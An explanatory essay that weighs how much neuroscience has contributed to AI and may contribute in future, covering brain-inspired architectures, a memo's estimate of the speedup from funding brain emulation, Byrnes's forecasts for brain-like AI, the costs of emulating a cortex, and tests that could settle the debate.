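Convolutional networks are the clearest case of borrowing from the brain. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in cat visual cortex that respond to an edge in one place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a small region. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on this plan in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar one to read handwritten digits. They used backpropagation rather than a learning rule taken from the cortex, and the shared weights that made the network practical have no known counterpart in the brain.

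Reinforcement learning came more from psychology than from neuroscience. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto drew on theories of how animals learn from reward and on mathematics that engineers used for planning. Sutton published the prediction-error method in 1988, nine years before Schultz, Dayan and Montague used it to explain dopamine. Similarly, AI researchers showed in 2017 that a program could benefit from predicting a range of possible rewards instead of the average, before Will Dabney and colleagues found signs in 2020 that dopamine cells in mice do something similar.

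Neuroscience also deserves less credit for replay in AI than people often assume. In 1992 Long-Ji Lin stored a program's past experiences and trained it on them repeatedly, so that it needed fewer new ones. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their well-known evidence of replay in the sleeping rat hippocampus. DeepMind called the method biologically inspired when it trained a network to play Atari games in 2015, but Lin's version was already more than twenty years old.

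*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a sceptical memo on the forum LessWrong, sorts 20 major advances in deep learning by how much neuroscience influenced them. It finds a strong influence on only two, the neural network itself and the convolutional network, both from 1989 or earlier, and a weak influence on five. The count understates neuroscience's contribution because it gives the neural network the same weight as an improved optimiser, although the other advances depend on it. Still, a contribution from the 1950s is poor evidence that neuroscience will supply more ideas.

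Engineers borrowed a wiring plan but trained it by other means, which matters when judging the prospects of a generic cortex. No learning rule measured in the cortex has become a standard way to train large AI systems.

### A day from $100 million

The memo also estimates how much sooner advanced AI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on brain emulation. It credits neuroscience with 3 per cent of AI progress and assumes that the money would equal 7 per cent of a year's spending on relevant neuroscience:

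0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

The result doesn't depend on how many years away advanced AI is. Over a longer period, the $100 million is a smaller share of total spending, but it also has more progress to speed up.

Anthropic's model Claude helped write the memo's main text and wrote most of the appendices, which contain this calculation. The appendices give inconsistent figures for annual spending on relevant neuroscience, $2 billion to $4 billion in one passage and $1 billion to $2 billion in another. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives an average of only about $0.5 billion a year for basic neuroscience. The acceleration would be small at any of these spending levels, about two days at $0.5 billion a year and about seven hours at $4 billion.

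The 3 per cent figure matters more, and it is a personal judgement. The memo calls zero the most likely value but gets a higher average by including less likely cases. It also considers a 20 per cent chance per decade that neuroscience provides a missing insight worth five years of AI progress, which would raise the contribution to 10 per cent. It then assumes that every dollar spent on neuroscience is equally likely to produce that insight.

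A project to find the cortex's learning rules and test them in a working circuit would be aiming at exactly such an insight. If one project accounted for a tenth of that 20 per cent chance, it would bring advanced AI forward by an average of five weeks:

0.1 × 0.2 × 5 years = 0.1 years.

Nobody knows whether a tenth is realistic. But an estimate of 0.8 days is equivalent to about a 1 in 2,300 chance that $100 million gains five years. Those odds might be fair for an emulation budget spent largely on microscopes, but they are harder to defend for a generic cortex, which needs no scan and so could leave more money for learning.

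### Why some researchers still look to the brain

In 2023 Anthony Zador and more than twenty colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, called for a research programme named NeuroAI. They argued that AI was weakest at what animals do easily, such as moving through a changing world, coping with new situations and using little energy. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match a real one. For example, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, or an artificial squirrel might have to leap between trees. The programme would train researchers in both neuroscience and AI, build shared virtual worlds for the tests and fund basic research on neural circuits.

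The NeuroAI programme is broader than the proposal to build a generic cortex. Zador attributes much of animal behaviour to inborn wiring, so a NeuroAI researcher might copy a squirrel's circuits and train the rest of the system by backpropagation. The programme could therefore succeed even if nobody discovers how cortical synapses change during learning.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence but that a system with a brain-like learning algorithm will. He thinks human-level AI is probably 5 to 25 years away. His main evidence is that humans invented farming, computers and rockets with a single brain design that evolved for life on the savannah. He accepts that nobody knows how the cortex works and calls the existing simulations "unimpressive toy models".

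He also expects the last stage to be quick. Once a brain-like system does anything impressive, he thinks making it superintelligent might take between zero and 30 person-years of research. Language models became useful early by imitating human writing, but a system that has to work things out for itself would need to overcome most of the hard problems before it was useful, so few would be left. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that language models needed a long series of small improvements because they depend on data and computing power, and that a brain-like system wouldn't need to repeat that process.

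Byrnes compared the search for this algorithm to trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had not managed despite a million-dollar prize, though an elegant proof might exist. He expects language models to be only handy tools in the search. The models' new results in mathematics are evidence against that view, but finding the cortex's algorithm may also require experiments on brains, which take time however clever the experimenter is.

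In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75 per cent chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, after a few years of work on efficiency. By 2025 he had come to expect that roughly one such card would also be enough for training.

He gets there by taking Carlsmith's count of spikes arriving at synapses, trimming the top of the range, and allowing one operation per spike, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He expects to save perhaps another factor of 100 by writing the brain's algorithm directly for the chip instead of simulating the neurons that carry it out, though he admits to "stating this without justification". He describes a perfectly faithful emulator of a 1990 games console that needed a processor running 1,000 times faster than the console's own, while rougher emulators worked well enough on PCs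 about eight times as fast as the console. However, nobody can yet check which shortcuts would break a simulated cortex, as the emulators' programmers could with a game.

Assuming that the card has enough memory is riskier than assuming it can do the arithmetic. Byrnes estimates that a brain's learned information is at most 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit on the card. A human-sized generic cortex needs about 1.9 petabytes, some 150,000 times as much. Even if a trained brain's knowledge could fit in 12.5 gigabytes, a brain that is still learning might need the spare synapses. Engineers often train a large network and then delete many of its weights, because a network that starts small tends to learn less well.

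Byrnes also expects training from birth to adult level to take a couple of weeks. Fitting twenty years of experience into two weeks would require running the simulation about 520 times faster than real time or dividing the experience among copies. What one copy learns from a single event is hard to transfer to the others.

Even if a brain-like algorithm worked, it might not remain a rival to existing AI for long. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argued in May 2026 that the large AI companies would adopt a new approach and quickly run it with enormous computing power. He also guessed that there was a 25 per cent chance of an advance as big as the language model within three years, using a rule of thumb based on the nine years since the last one. The rule of thumb is weak evidence for the timing, but his argument about adoption is stronger. A commenter on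 *Foom & Doom 1* adds that developers could combine a brain-like learner with language models or train it partly by imitation, which would make progress more gradual than Byrnes expects.

### The price of running a cortex

The memo's most persuasive argument is about price. It estimates that emulating one person would take about 20,000 H100s, which rent for about $2 an hour each, or $40,000 an hour in total. At one to five times natural speed, an hour of the emulation's thought would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. A language model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents. The emulation would need several hours, so the same document would cost roughly a million times more.

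The figure of 20,000 depends mainly on memory. The memo starts from the five-compartment neurons that Zanichelli and colleagues analysed and adds long-term plasticity. At 32 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 5.4 petabytes. Storing some numbers less precisely and deleting the weakest synapses brings this down to about 2 petabytes. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation still works after such deletions, and without the deletions the price doubles.

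Simulating a generic cortex instead of a particular person's would avoid the one-off cost of scanning a brain, perhaps $4 billion, but it would not by itself lower the running cost, because the simulation would still have to store its synapses. At human size, holding the local connections alone would take 24,000 H100s, at a cost of $48,000 an hour.

The saving comes from building something smaller or simpler. The memo's limit of five times natural speed, for example, comes from the time the chips need to update five-compartment neurons. Point neurons need less than a hundredth of that arithmetic, so memory and communication would set the limit instead. A smaller brain is cheaper still. Schons estimates that a mouse brain made of the simplest neurons would need about 20 graphics processors. The table applies the rental price of $2 an hour to several learners and adds the cost of raising each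 one at natural speed.

| Learner | Hardware | Cost per hour | Cost of upbringing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain, simplest neurons (Schons) | 20 processors | $40 | $58,000 for two months |
| Human-sized generic cortex | 24,000 H100s | $48,000 | $8.4 billion for 20 years |
| Carlsmith's central estimate | 15 H100s | $30 | $5 million for 20 years |
| Byrnes's forecast | One gaming card | Under $2 | Under $350,000 for 20 years |

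Carlsmith's estimate leaves out learning and assumes plentiful memory, so the third row is optimistic. The mouse figure is for simulating activity, and adding plasticity might double it. Even so, testing the idea in a mouse-sized learner is affordable. AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so the largest could also afford a human-sized learner if they believed it would work.

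A human-sized cortex at $48,000 an hour would have to become 240 times cheaper for its labour to match the professional's price of $200 an hour. The comparison with language models is less exact, because a model may write many hidden tokens of reasoning before it answers. Even if a model used 100,000 tokens for the document, at $30 per million, it would cost $3, and the emulation would cost tens of thousands of times more. A direct simulation of the cortex therefore can't compete with existing AI on price. It could compete only if its builders learned enough from it to write a much cheaper algorithm, which other AI developers would want too.

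### Observations that would change minds

Byrnes doesn't expect language models ever to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, and he says that such a result would count heavily against his view. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* still lists running a business among the things AI struggles to do.

In March 2026, Byrnes proposed a quicker test in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. An experimenter would train a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then give it textbooks on the subject. He predicts that it would fail hard questions that the books don't answer directly. The ideas build on one another, and a model with frozen weights has to work them out again for every word it writes. A person would study the books for weeks, and her synapses would change as she learned.

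Byrnes's critics reply that a model can write explanations for itself and build on them, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write better ones. One critic pointed to a method from the company Sakana that turns a document directly into changes to a model's weights, but Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. The dispute could therefore continue even after a product succeeds. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, but the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as solving it. The linear algebra test is better because it has a clear result.

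Sceptics of the brain route should change their minds if a cortical learning rule beats backpropagation with the same data and computing power, and its lead grows as the networks get larger. A shrinking lead would support the memo's low estimate of what neuroscience has left to offer. Such a rule might reduce the amount of data that networks need, which *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay that broadly accepts the case for scaling, lists among the puzzles that scaling doesn't explain.

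The case for NeuroAI would be weaker if an artificial squirrel passed the embodied Turing test after ordinary training, with nothing taken from neuroscience. The spillover argument would gain most if an AI company were training its main models with a new plasticity rule a year or two after a laboratory published it.
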